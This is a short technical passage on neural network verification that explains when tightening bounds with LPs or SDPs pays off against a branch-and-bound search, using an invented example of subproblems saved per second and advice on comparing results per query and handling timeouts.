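A late layer is a good place to start tightening bounds because fast bounds are usually loosest there. If the results are poor, tightening an earlier layer may still help, but the poor results are a reason to keep that trial small too.

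The user can measure the number of neurons stabilized per second before the second search, and so quickly rule out a method that achieves almost nothing. The number of subproblems saved per second of tightening is more informative, because the user can compare it directly with the search speed. In the invented example, the search handles 500 subproblems per second. The LPs save 667 per second of tightening, so they reduce total time from the first query. The SDPs save 50, a tenth of the search speed, so it takes ten queries for their total time to match that of searching without tightening.

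One hard query can account for most of the time saved, so the results should be compared for each query as well as in total. If tightening helps only on hard queries, the verifier can start with a short search and tighten the bounds only when that search fails. If a query times out both with and without tightening, the result shows only that tightening was not enough within the time limit. A query that times out in only one of the two runs should be counted as gained or lost, not included in an average.
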